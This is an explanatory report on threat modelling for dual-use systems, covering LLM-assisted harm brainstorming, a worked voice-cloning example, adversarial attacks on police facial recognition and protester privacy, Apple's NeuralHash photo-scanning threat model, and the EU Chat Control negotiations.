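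Twenty-nine practitioners, most of them with no particular interest in responsible AI, looked for harms in their own projects. Each worked first without stories and then with either the surprising stories or plainer ones, both written by a language model. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long on the task as those who read the plain ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether these harms were likely. In a separate comparison of 240 stories, 89% of the surprising ones were relevant to the system, against 98% of the plain ones, and some were too dramatic to believe. A team using them might focus on spectacular accidents and neglect ordinary fraud.

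Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, did have experts judge the quality of the harms. They asked 24 practitioners who were not privacy specialists to each assess one of two imaginary products, a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. All listed intended and unintended uses, picked three privacy risks and proposed remedies. Half used a language model that made suggestions, and half used a plain template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which method had produced them. On a six-point scale, the language-model group's risks averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, against 4.06 and 4.49 for the template group.

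The experts were less impressed by the remedies, giving them an average of 3.86 across both groups for dealing with the risks, just below "slightly agree". The experiment also cannot show how much the template itself helped, since everyone had one tool or the other. Still, some prompting seems necessary, because people may be reluctant to think badly of their customers. One participant who tried an early version of the tool admitted that they didn't like to assume "our user doing something pretty bad".

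### Worked example: a voice-cloning service

In this invented example, a small company plans a service that copies a voice from a 30-second recording and reads out whatever the user types. Based on a pilot, the team expects 20,000 voice-copying requests a month. About 19,000 would come from people copying their own voice. Another 600 would involve someone else who has agreed, such as a narrator working for a publisher, and 200 would come from patients who have lost their speech and have only old recordings. In the remaining 200, the speaker would not have consented.

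The team starts by setting good uses beside misuses of the same function.

| Good use | Who wants it | Misuse | Who would try it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in one's former voice | Patients with motor neurone disease | Phoning a grandmother in her grandson's voice to ask for bail money | Fraud gangs, for money |
| Producing an audiobook without weeks in a studio | Publishers and narrators | Using a narrator's voice for books she never agreed to | A paying customer, to avoid her fee |
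| Dubbing a lecture in the lecturer's own voice | Teachers and charities | Faking a speech by a candidate before an election | Political activists, to change votes |
| Recording bedtime stories | Parents working abroad | Leaving abusive messages in someone else's voice | A former partner, for revenge |

The NeurIPS code of ethics (2026) lists fraud, harassment and the impersonation of public figures among the deceptive uses researchers should consider, and all three appear in the table. The NeurIPS guidance also covers harms that can occur without an attacker. Narrators could lose work even if no customer misused the service, and the service might misread the dose in a patient's message to a carer. Making the service harder to misuse would not help with either harm, so the team addresses them separately by paying narrators and testing pronunciation.

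None of the attackers can see inside the model, but they differ in ways that affect the choice of defence. A fraud gang has a short clip from social media, a stolen bank card and time for hundreds of attempts, so obstacles that each delay it by a few minutes will add up. A former partner may have hours of recordings and only one target, and might force that person to cooperate. The dishonest publisher has a valid account and a genuine recording of the narrator giving consent.

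| Defence | Whom it hinders | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker reads a random sentence aloud, and software compares the voice with the recording | Anyone with only a recording | Patients who cannot read aloud, and people whom the software fails to recognise |
| A filter blocks texts containing words such as "bail" or "transfer" | Gangs that do not reword their scripts | Crime novelists, and patients whose private conversations the company would scan |
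| Each recording carries an inaudible watermark | People posting fakes on sites that check for it | Patients, if a bank's phone system begins to reject marked speech |
| The company keeps logs that link recordings to verified identities for 90 days | People who fear being traced | All users, if the logs leak |
| The model runs only on the company's servers | People who would remove the other defences from their own copy | Patients without a reliable internet connection |

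The consent reading is the strongest defence. In tests it stops 170 of the 200 unauthorised copies. It also rejects all 200 patients, who can't read aloud, and 392 (2%) of the 19,600 legitimate speakers who can. The service would turn away 592 legitimate users a month, about 3.5 for each unauthorised copy it prevents. Patients make 1% of the requests but are a third of the legitimate users turned away, and they have the fewest alternatives.

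The team therefore lets rejected speakers try once more, which lets through half of the 392 but also 10 of the unauthorised copies. It also lets patients apply through a speech therapist, who confirms their identity and the source of the recording. This is a form of trusted access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It works for 180 of the 200 patients and takes staff half an hour per case, or 100 hours a month, which the company pays for.

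| | Legitimate users turned away | Unauthorised copies made |
|---|---|---|
| No consent reading | 0 | 200 |
| Consent reading, one attempt | 592 | 30 |
| Second attempt and therapist route | 216 | 40 |

The changes let in 376 more legitimate users but also allow 10 more unauthorised copies. These numbers alone can't settle whether the changes are worthwhile, because one unauthorised copy might cost a pensioner her savings, while most of the rejected speakers would lose only a convenience. The therapist route is easy to defend because it added no unauthorised copies in the tests. The second attempt is harder to defend. The team allows it because the software makes more mistakes with people who stammer or have strong accents, so a single attempt would exclude them disproportionately.

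The company decides to launch with the amended consent reading, the watermark and the logs, and to keep the model on its own servers. Patients may download recorded phrases to use offline. The team rejects the text filter because a gang could rewrite its script in a minute, while patients would be permanently monitored. It also records that a grandmother on the telephone will get no warning from the watermark, and that the consent reading will not stop the publisher or a former partner who uses force. Narrators will therefore be notified of every new project that uses their voice and can withdraw consent, and anyone can ask the company to block copies of their own voice.

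The team will review the decision after three months, using fraud reports and complaints from rejected users. If investigators trace more than five frauds a month to second attempts, the team will replace second attempts with a video call to a staff member. That would cost the company more and make people with stammers or strong accents wait longer, but it would not shut them out.

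## Facial recognition: when the attackers are protesters

Police who scan a crowd can't assume, as the voice-cloning company could, that anyone attacking their system means harm. Some of the people trying to defeat the cameras only want to attend a protest without the authorities learning their names. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued that hardening such a system is therefore a political choice. A defence that recognises masked faces works against both protesters and bank robbers, because the software can't distinguish between them.

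Two of the paper's four authors had raised the idea earlier. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues asked researchers to consider the "dual use of adversarial examples", such as 3D-printed glasses that help dissidents evade face detection. Albert also worked on the later survey of NeurIPS impact statements, which found that most authors still treated robustness as good in itself.

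Security engineers usually think of a system's owner as the victim of an attack. That makes sense for an email provider, whose customers want it to block spam. But the people facial recognition identifies often had no say in its deployment and cannot opt out. Albert and colleagues cite a 2019 announcement in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, said machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived" but did not mention who might try to deceive it.

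### Three attacks and their uses

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, straightens and crops it, and converts it into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, and the software reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Albert and colleagues describe good uses for three kinds of attack.

Membership inference tests whether a particular photo was in a model's training data. A woman who suspects that a company trained its model on her holiday photos could submit them and see whether it gives them unusually high confidence scores. The result might help her decide whether to sue. A blackmailer could use the same method to find out whether someone's picture was in a training set of police custody photos. The company could stop both of them by hiding confidence scores, limiting queries or training with differential privacy. However,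 the woman needs the attack only because the company won't tell her where it got its pictures. If it published a datasheet and answered individual requests, it could block the blackmailer without depriving her of the information.

Facial recognition models compare faces by converting them to numbers. An adversarial example can be a picture altered so that these numbers no longer resemble those of the person shown. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest this way before publishing them, so that nobody can use software to list who was there. A fugitive can try to avoid recognition with patterned glasses, and a thief can try to make his face match that of a phone's owner. Developers can harden a model by training it on altered or partly covered faces. The hardened model would recognise more fugitives, but it would also identify people in the photographer's pictures, including pictures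 published years earlier.

Model inversion uses a model's confidence scores to recover a person's likeness. Albert and colleagues suggest that such attacks could reveal whether a lender's model considers race or gender. Their example is closer to model stealing, which Siva Kumar and colleagues had treated as a separate attack. An auditor would copy the lender's model by sending it many invented applications, then examine the copy. The distinction affects which defence the lender should choose. Withholding exact scores makes it harder to reconstruct an applicant's data, but an auditor can still compare decisions for applicants who differ only in race or gender. A strict limit on queries would stop both the auditor and competitors trying to copy the model.

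### An escalation in four steps

Albert and colleagues also warn that hardening can lead to more intrusive surveillance. They imagine a state that uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest:

1. Protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, and protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse it.
3. The state hardens its software with a toolkit from the technology company Baidu, and protesters put on 3D-printed glasses.
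4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The protesters end up worse off than they started, because a walk is harder to disguise than a face. The scenario is plausible, but governments can also reach the last step without going through the others. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has moved ahead with a contract for an eye-scanning tool, and links the agency's interest in new technology to $75 billion in extra funding. *How ICE Will Spy On Protesters* (Laperruque, 2026) describes software that lets ICE list the phones present at several protests and follow one of them to its owner's home. A mask doesn't protect against this tracking, and a vendor that refused to harden its facial recognition would not have prevented either purchase.

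### Criminals who avoid recognition

Criminals also benefit when facial recognition is easy to fool, because a pattern that hides protesters from cameras might hide them too. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports that London's Metropolitan Police compares passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, and has used the technology to help arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. In one case, the cameras picked out a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl, and he went back to prison.

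How much criminals gain depends on the method of evasion. Fawkes, a free tool from the University of Chicago, "cloaks" photos by making small changes to them before people post them online. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) concede that criminals could use it, but expect it to have less effect on agencies with legal access to photo collections of their own. The London watchlist supports this, because it consists mainly of custody photos, which a fugitive cannot cloak.

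Face paint alters what the camera records, so it could help a fugitive in London. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) reply in *Adversarial Camouflage* that covering the face is simpler and hides it better. This answers the worry about criminals well, but it also means that most protesters would be better off with a mask, at least where masks are legal. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the researchers suggest that patterns in a restricted range of colours could also suit military applications.

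### Why cloaked photos stop working

Fawkes changes a photo so that the numbers facial recognition software computes from it resemble another person's. If a company trains its software on the altered photos, the software learns the wrong features for the user and should fail to match her to an ordinary picture from a street camera. Shan and colleagues reported protection of at least 95%, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. By April 2021, people had downloaded the tool 500,000 times.

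In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) found that Fawkes gave much weaker protection when they tested it on a larger collection of photos. They compared it with their own tool, also called LowKey, and measured how often each service still recognised the user.

| How often the service recognised the user | Unprotected photos | Photos cloaked with Fawkes | Photos cloaked with LowKey |
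|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match is correct | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, user is among the 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match is correct | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters most for surveillance because police often work from a list of possible suspects. Fawkes made almost no difference by that measure.

LowKey's success didn't last either. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that users cloak a photo once, while a company that has copied it can try every new model on it for years. They tested both tools on photos of celebrities. A standard model misidentified unprotected users 8% of the time and cloaked users 55–77% of the time. The researchers then ran the cloaking tools on other celebrities' photos and trained a model to treat the cloaked and original versions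 alike. Its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average user. They also built a detector that found cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so cloaking a photo could itself attract police attention.

A company can defeat the tools without knowing about them. The updated version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a newer recognition model, and LowKey failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. Switching to a better cloak did not protect users who had already cloaked photos with an older one. When users had cloaked half their pictures with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, a model that the new version could otherwise fool completely was wrong only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked photo also broke the protection.

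The experiments made the company's task easier in some ways, because the photos were already cropped and only one person at a time used a cloak. But the company's advantage comes from acting last, and it would still act last if the photos were messier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that cloaking may reduce some people's privacy if they post photos they would otherwise have kept offline.

The researchers hardened the software by combining a robust model with a more accurate one, and the combination matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best single model. Loss of accuracy often discourages developers from hardening a system, but here it would give a company little reason to hold back, and most of the harm from hardening would fall on the people in the photos.

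Researchers have continued to develop cloaks. *AuraMask* (2026) is designed to make altered photos attractive enough that people want to post them, and *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reports an average protection rate of 95.91% for a new method. Test conditions can inflate such figures. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the evaluations of 13 earlier methods. Most had fed the software a whole photo or a roughly cropped face, whereas real systems straighten the face first. With that step included, the success rate of a standard attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, and on three modern recognition models the attack lost 90–98% of its protection.

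Designing the cloak with this step in mind restored much of the protection, adding 24 to 58 percentage points on those models and a commercial service. LowKey already used this approach in 2021, but later researchers dropped it. Three of the 13 methods came without evaluation code, which makes such mistakes harder to find. Even better tests can't show whether a cloak will work against future software.

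### Painted faces

People who alter their appearance in front of a camera have an advantage over people who cloak photos, because they can change their disguise after the camera's operator has chosen a defence. But they usually can't test the disguise on the police's software, so they have to hope that a pattern designed against other models will work.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a computer to find stripes and chevrons that confuse several facial recognition models, then painted them on volunteers. They took 1,120 photos of 20 people, with and without paint, and tested ten models. Average recognition accuracy fell from 99.5% without paint to 80.2% with the best pattern. A random pattern only reduced it to 94.9%, so the design mattered. But the larger and newer models mostly stayed above 90%. In simulations on generated images, the best pattern had reduced average accuracy to 26.2%.

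An accuracy of 80% would not keep a protester anonymous for long on a route with many cameras. Face paint can still serve as a protest even if the cameras recognise the wearer. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group that wears make-up designed to trick facial recognition, but whose real purpose is to oppose its use by the police.

### The same defence on a phone and in a crowd

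Several of the painted volunteers reported that they could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID. Cherepanova and colleagues distinguish between verification, which checks whether a person is who they say they are, and identification, which searches a collection of photos to find out who someone is. Unlocking a phone requires verification, while crowd surveillance relies on identification.

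Suppose a vendor trains its model to recognise faces despite patterned glasses or paint, and sells it for both purposes.

| | Phone unlocking | Crowd surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the system | The phone's owner | A police force or government agency |
| Likely attacker | A thief who wants to pass as the owner | A protester or fugitive who wants to avoid a match |
| Effect of the training | The thief's glasses stop working, and the owner can unlock the phone while wearing face paint | The software identifies more fugitives and more protesters |
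| Who may be worse off | Hardly anyone except the thief | People who have a good reason to stay anonymous |

The vendor could instead set a stricter match threshold, which makes it harder for a thief to pass as the phone's owner but easier for a protester to avoid recognition. The owner would then have to type a passcode more often. Another option is a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is seeing a living person rather than a photo or a mask. Biometric Update's *Biometrics’ growing role in daily life necessitates liveness detection upgrades* reports that the identity company Yoti rebuilt its check to withstand highly sophisticated attacks. Such a check protects accounts and phones but would do little to identify a marcher in face paint. A vendor can therefore protect phone owners without strengthening crowd surveillance, as long as it considers the two attackers separately.

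Who loses from hardening also depends on which photos police search. If they search only a watchlist of people wanted for serious crimes, better recognition has little direct effect on marchers who aren't on it, but it affects everyone if officers can search the whole population's passport photos.

### London and Minneapolis

The Metropolitan Police publishes some evidence about its system. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, with a database of 10,000 records. It found one false match per 6,000 faces and no statistically significant race or gender bias at specified thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new*. Critics object that error rates differ by skin colour at lower thresholds. The police also report 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. These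 numbers exclude wanted people whom the cameras missed, so they don't measure evasion. They also don't address a protester's objection to being identified correctly.

On 16 May 2026, the force used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. It said intelligence had suggested that someone attending an anti-immigration march might threaten public safety (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). Officers placed the cameras on the approaches to the march, not on the route. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) replied that a biometric identity check "cannot become a prerequisite for free speech". The month before, the group had lost a court challenge to the force's use of the technology.

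The Metropolitan Police is expanding its use of facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports plans for cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch (2026) noted in a statement opposing the move that 100 officers began trying out handheld face scanning in November. Live cameras compare faces with a watchlist that officers create for each operation and delete afterwards, so the software can identify only people on that list.

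Mobile Fortify has a much wider reach, letting US immigration agents photograph a person and search government records that include passport and visa photos. The US border agency, CBP, developed the app from technology it already used at ports of entry, and ICE adopted it later. During a large immigration operation in Minneapolis in early 2026, agents also scanned people near protests. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports that Nicole Cleland, a volunteer who observes ICE, says an agent she had never met addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition.

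Abdikafi Abdullahi, a US citizen whom agents scanned in an airport car park, says the app identified him as someone called Ali. Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America’s surveillance future* (2026) reports his account and notes that the Department of Homeland Security has not disclosed the app's error rate. Better recognition would have helped Abdullahi, but it would only have made Cleland easier to identify. The department calls the app lawful, and officials say it has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, a claim outsiders cannot check without an error rate. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE intends to give a face-scanning app that checks immigration status to other agencies, potentially more than a thousand of them.

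### What vendors can refuse

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and check how customers will use their products. They say vendors should refuse governments with poor human rights records, and should not help any client harden a system if doing so would endanger people's rights. Vendors should also design products to log client use and attacks, and to shut down if misused. Individual engineers should ask where the systems they secure will run.

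These recommendations draw on measures for commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used to track activists. The comparison is useful because in both industries the people at risk are not the vendor's customers, so they cannot put pressure on the vendor by taking their business elsewhere. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing systematic abuse of spyware.

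NEC's position shows how hard it would be to apply the rule on clients. The company supplies the technology behind Mobile Fortify, but ICE gets it through CBP's licence. NEC could have refused to sell to ICE and still ended up supplying the agency, unless its contract with CBP ruled out sharing. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, the app sends faces to the same systems that check travellers at the border. If NEC hardened those systems to catch travellers with false passports, ICE agents on the street would probably benefit too. A contract would have to restrict both what customers do with the software and who else may use it.

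Limits on how facial recognition is used can also loosen over time. Clearview AI, which has collected more than 50 billion images from the internet, has said that its work for the Department of Homeland Security focuses on child exploitation and cybercrime. A later $3.75 million contract added investigations of attacks on law enforcement, and critics fear this could lead to searches for protesters.

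Refusing a customer works best when the vendor has something hard to replace, such as Clearview's image collection. *Protego* (2025) notes that Microsoft's cloud service now requires manual approval for facial recognition, but that many high-quality models are free. Refusing to help with hardening has a similar weakness. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated the cloaking tools using public photos and the tools themselves, and a national agency could hire engineers to do the same. Refusal would be a bigger obstacle for a small police force without such engineers.

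The proposed logs could harm the people they are supposed to protect, because a record of everyone who tried to hide from a camera is also a list of suspected protesters. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended logs partly to help investigators trace and prosecute attackers, and they thought US anti-hacking law might cover some altered images. A vendor could reduce the danger by counting attacks without storing faces. Automatic shutdown is harder to get right, because software that can't distinguish protesters from robbers would also struggle to detect misuse by its owner.

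Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation to protect them from facial recognition, and the limits of vendors' promises support that view. The British government plans a legal framework for police use, with an independent regulator. To judge a defence, the regulator would need to know which disguises it is meant to defeat, whose photos the police can search, and whether the police may use facial recognition at protests.

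## Apple's photo scanning: a threat model published before launch

In August 2021, Apple published the kind of information that a regulator of police facial recognition would need, but about its own photo-scanning system, which it had not yet launched. The company wanted iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. About a week after announcing the plan, Apple (2021) set out possible misuses and its answers to them in a *Security Threat Model Review*. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that Apple was responding to fears of government mass surveillance. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

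Most technology companies that look for child sexual abuse images do so on their own servers. Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device instead. Apple argued in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that its method was better for privacy because server scanning covers every photo that every user stores.

### How the system would have worked

The threat model review and Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a technical summary, describe six steps:

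1. Child-safety organisations convert known abuse images into hashes, which are short strings of bits that serve as fingerprints. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations in at least two jurisdictions have supplied, encrypts them and builds the list into the operating system.
2. When a user uploads a photo, the phone computes its hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash.
3. The phone compares this hash with the encrypted list, using a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone and its owner. It uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy.
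4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches.
5. A second hash function, which runs only on Apple's servers, checks the low-resolution copies.
6. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show child abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

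NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone crops a picture slightly, resizes it or turns it black and white. Changing a single pixel would change an ordinary cryptographic hash completely. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) explains that a neural network first describes the photo with 128 numbers, much as facial recognition software does with a face. Each of the hash's 96 bits then records which side of a different fixed plane those numbers fall on, and two photos match only if all 96 bits agree.

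The threshold uses secret sharing, which splits a key into many shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it. In Apple's example, there are a thousand shares and a threshold of ten, so someone with nine shares learns nothing about the key. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold.

### Misuses that Apple considered

Apple went through the process step by step, looking for ways that governments, attackers or its own staff could misuse it.

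| Possible misuse or failure | Apple's answer |
|---|---|
| A government adds other images to the list, or an organisation does so by mistake | Hashes must come from two jurisdictions, and a person checks the matches |
| Apple gives one person's phone a different list | Every phone receives the same operating system, and users can compare their list's fingerprint with the one Apple publishes |
| Apple secretly changes the list for everyone | Auditors can confirm that it contains only hashes the organisations have in common |
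| The software searches for something else | Security researchers can inspect the code on the phone |
| Apple looks at ordinary photos | Its servers cannot decrypt vouchers that do not match |
| Chance errors expose an innocent user | Thirty matches, then human review |
| Someone alters harmless pictures so that they match | The second hash, then human review |
| A government pressures the reviewers | They see only accounts above the threshold, and Apple will refuse such demands |

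Apple explicitly assumed that the list might contain hashes of the wrong images. It could not check, because the law does not allow the company to hold the original abuse images. Apple was candid in publishing this assumption, which explains why so many of the safeguards concern the list.

Apple changed its answer about government demands within days. In the first version of its FAQ, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021), Apple said that it would refuse demands to add other images and mentioned human review. In a revised version, it added that the design would prevent such additions, citing the rule about two jurisdictions and the identical list on every phone. Users could check some of these new safeguards, rather than relying only on Apple's promise to refuse.

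The review also covered a separate feature in Apple's Messages app that warns children about nude pictures and can notify the parents of those under 13. Apple considered the risk that an abusive partner might force an adult to join a family account as a child. The victim would see two warnings before the phone notified anyone, and could cancel without the partner finding out.

Apple listed seven security and privacy requirements for photo scanning. None of them concerns how many offenders the system should catch, and the review does not discuss offenders who try to avoid detection. They could easily have done so by switching off iCloud Photos, which would have stopped the phone from checking anything.

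### What a threshold of 30 does

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the hashes of NCMEC's collection and got three false matches. For safety, it assumed a higher error rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. The assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one, though Apple described it as two orders of magnitude more cautious.

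Suppose a billion people each store 10,000 innocent photos. If each photo has probability *p* of a false match, a user with *n* photos gets *np* false matches on average. When *np* is small and the errors are independent, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly (*np*)^*k* / *k*!. At Apple's assumed rate, *np* is 0.01. The table shows how many innocent accounts the system would send to human review.

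| Matches required | Innocent accounts flagged, measured error rate | Innocent accounts flagged, assumed error rate | Matching abuse images an offender could store unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 10 million | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 165 | 2 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 4 |
| 30 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 29 |

A threshold of five would meet Apple's target for these users. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one, and by the same formula 30 would protect even someone with five million photos. This caution helps innocent users but harms abused children, because an offender could keep 29 known images in iCloud and Apple could neither see them nor learn that the account had any matches.

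The calculation depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful. People take bursts of almost identical photos, and a perceptual hash is designed to treat those alike, so one false match could become 30. A reviewer should notice the mistake, but only after seeing low-resolution copies of someone's private photos. The formula also doesn't protect against a person who deliberately sends someone 30 altered pictures.

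### What outsiders found

Apple had already shipped an early version of NeuralHash in the iPhone's iOS 14 operating system. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues report in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that outsiders took barely two weeks to reconstruct it. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had altered pictures to create collisions, which are unrelated pictures with the same hash, and had released a toolkit for making more.

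Researchers also found accidental collisions in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures. Comparing every picture with every other involves about 98 trillion pairs, so a few collisions are compatible with a low error rate. Deliberate collisions were more serious because an attacker could make as many as needed to frame someone or overwhelm Apple's reviewers.

Apple replied that it had planned for this. The threat model review had already described altered pictures, and the second hash was meant to reject them. Attackers could not study that hash because it never left Apple's servers. Researchers have measured the value of this kind of secrecy for image classifiers, but nobody outside Apple could test it here. Abelson and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues in which changes that defeated one perceptual hash often defeated others. But that research was about hiding pictures.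 Making a harmless picture match the same abuse image under two different hashes should be harder, and the picture would still have to get past a reviewer.

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and tested it more systematically. They used 20,580 pictures of dogs in place of the secret list, then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each matched one of the dogs. This worked about 90% of the time, often with changes that were hard to notice. They could also prevent matches, because tiny computed changes altered the hash of every picture they tried. Many ordinary edits altered it too.

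Evasion was a bigger problem for Apple than forged matches. The second hash, the threshold and the reviewers protect people from false accusations, but they apply only to photos that match, so they can't catch an abuse image altered to avoid matching. Abelson and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which nearly imperceptible changes could hide 99.9% of images from scanners of this type. A scanner loose enough to catch those images would flag more other images than people could review.

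Struppek and colleagues also tested whether a hash reveals anything about the photo. Using only the hash, a program picked the photo's correct category out of 85 in 8.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% by chance. Apple's design limited this small leak by encrypting the hashes of photos that did not match.

### Supporters and critics

Apple had asked outside experts to assess the system. The cryptographers Bellare and Pinkas, each in a *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, confirmed that Apple would learn nothing about photos that were not on the list. Pinkas added that even matching photos would stay encrypted below the threshold. The computer vision researcher Forsyth (2021) wrote *Apple’s CSAM detection technology* in July, before the public announcement. In a passage quoted by techyes, he expected the system to significantly increase the likelihood of finding people who own or trade such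 pictures.

The critics mostly accepted the cryptography but objected to putting a scanner on the phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that even a thoroughly documented backdoor "is still a backdoor", according to Threatpost. Abelson and colleagues, 14 security researchers including inventors of widely used encryption methods, made the most detailed case. They compared client-side scanning with antivirus software, which also searches a device but protects its owner, whereas Apple's scanner would work against the owner if it found anything.

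Their main argument was that only policy kept the system within its limits. With small changes, Apple could extend the list, lower the threshold or scan photos that users had not uploaded. Governments would have a reason to demand this, and Apple had given way before. It had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Abelson and colleagues also mention Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement.

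They also doubted the two-jurisdiction rule, because governments can cooperate. Russia and Belarus could both submit the hash of a protest photo, and Apple would have to accept it or redefine its rule. An audit might not expose the photo, because auditors could confirm that both lists contained the hash but could not look at the illegal images to see what it represented.

Apple answered the protest photo objection by saying that a reviewer would see a user's matched photos only after 30 matches, and would file no report on pictures of a protest. The government would therefore have to pressure Apple's reviewers too. This is a real obstacle, but it depends on Apple's willingness to refuse, which the critics doubted.

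The danger of a wider search existed before client-side scanning, because a government can also order a company to search photos on its servers. Apple's design covered no more photos than a server scan would, since it applied only to those that users uploaded to iCloud. But a scanner on the phone could later be extended to everything on it, while a server scan can reach only what people upload. How much this matters depends on how likely one thinks Apple would be to give in to government pressure, which a threat model can't settle.

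### Delay and cancellation

Apple postponed the launch at the beginning of September 2021, as *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* noted at the time. Abelson and colleagues praised the company for the delay and for publishing its design in advance. Apple abandoned photo scanning in December 2022, according to a list of earlier posts in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). It kept the nudity warnings in Messages.

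Apple gave its reasons in a 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to search iCloud for abuse images. Erik Neuenschwander, who oversaw user privacy and child safety at Apple, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. In 2021, Apple had told users that its design prevented scanning from expanding to other content, so the company had moved close to its critics' position.

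### The European proposal in 2026

The argument has since continued in the European Union, where legislators are negotiating a law on child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission proposed in May 2022 that authorities could order companies to scan private messages for abuse images and grooming of children. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies cannot search these messages on their servers, so they would have to scan them on users' devices. The European Parliament's 2023 position exempted encrypted messages. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its position.

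A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules let companies scan messages voluntarily until it expired in April 2026. In July, more members of the Parliament voted against reviving it than for it, but Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that the opponents fell short of the 360 votes needed to block the Council's text. They did obtain an exclusion for encrypted messages, which also covers messages before a phone encrypts them. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that this rules out client-side scanning under the revived exemption, which runs until April 2028.

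The permanent law could be different. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Then a proposal by Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, leaked on 1 December. It would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them.

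The Irish proposal would also let authorities order searches of individual users or parts of a service for both known and new abuse images (HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*). The Parliament wants to limit searches to suspects, with a judge's approval. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that compiles hashes of abuse images, told TechRadar (*Chat Control*) that searching only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. The foundation considers the technology for matching known images effective and compatible with privacy.

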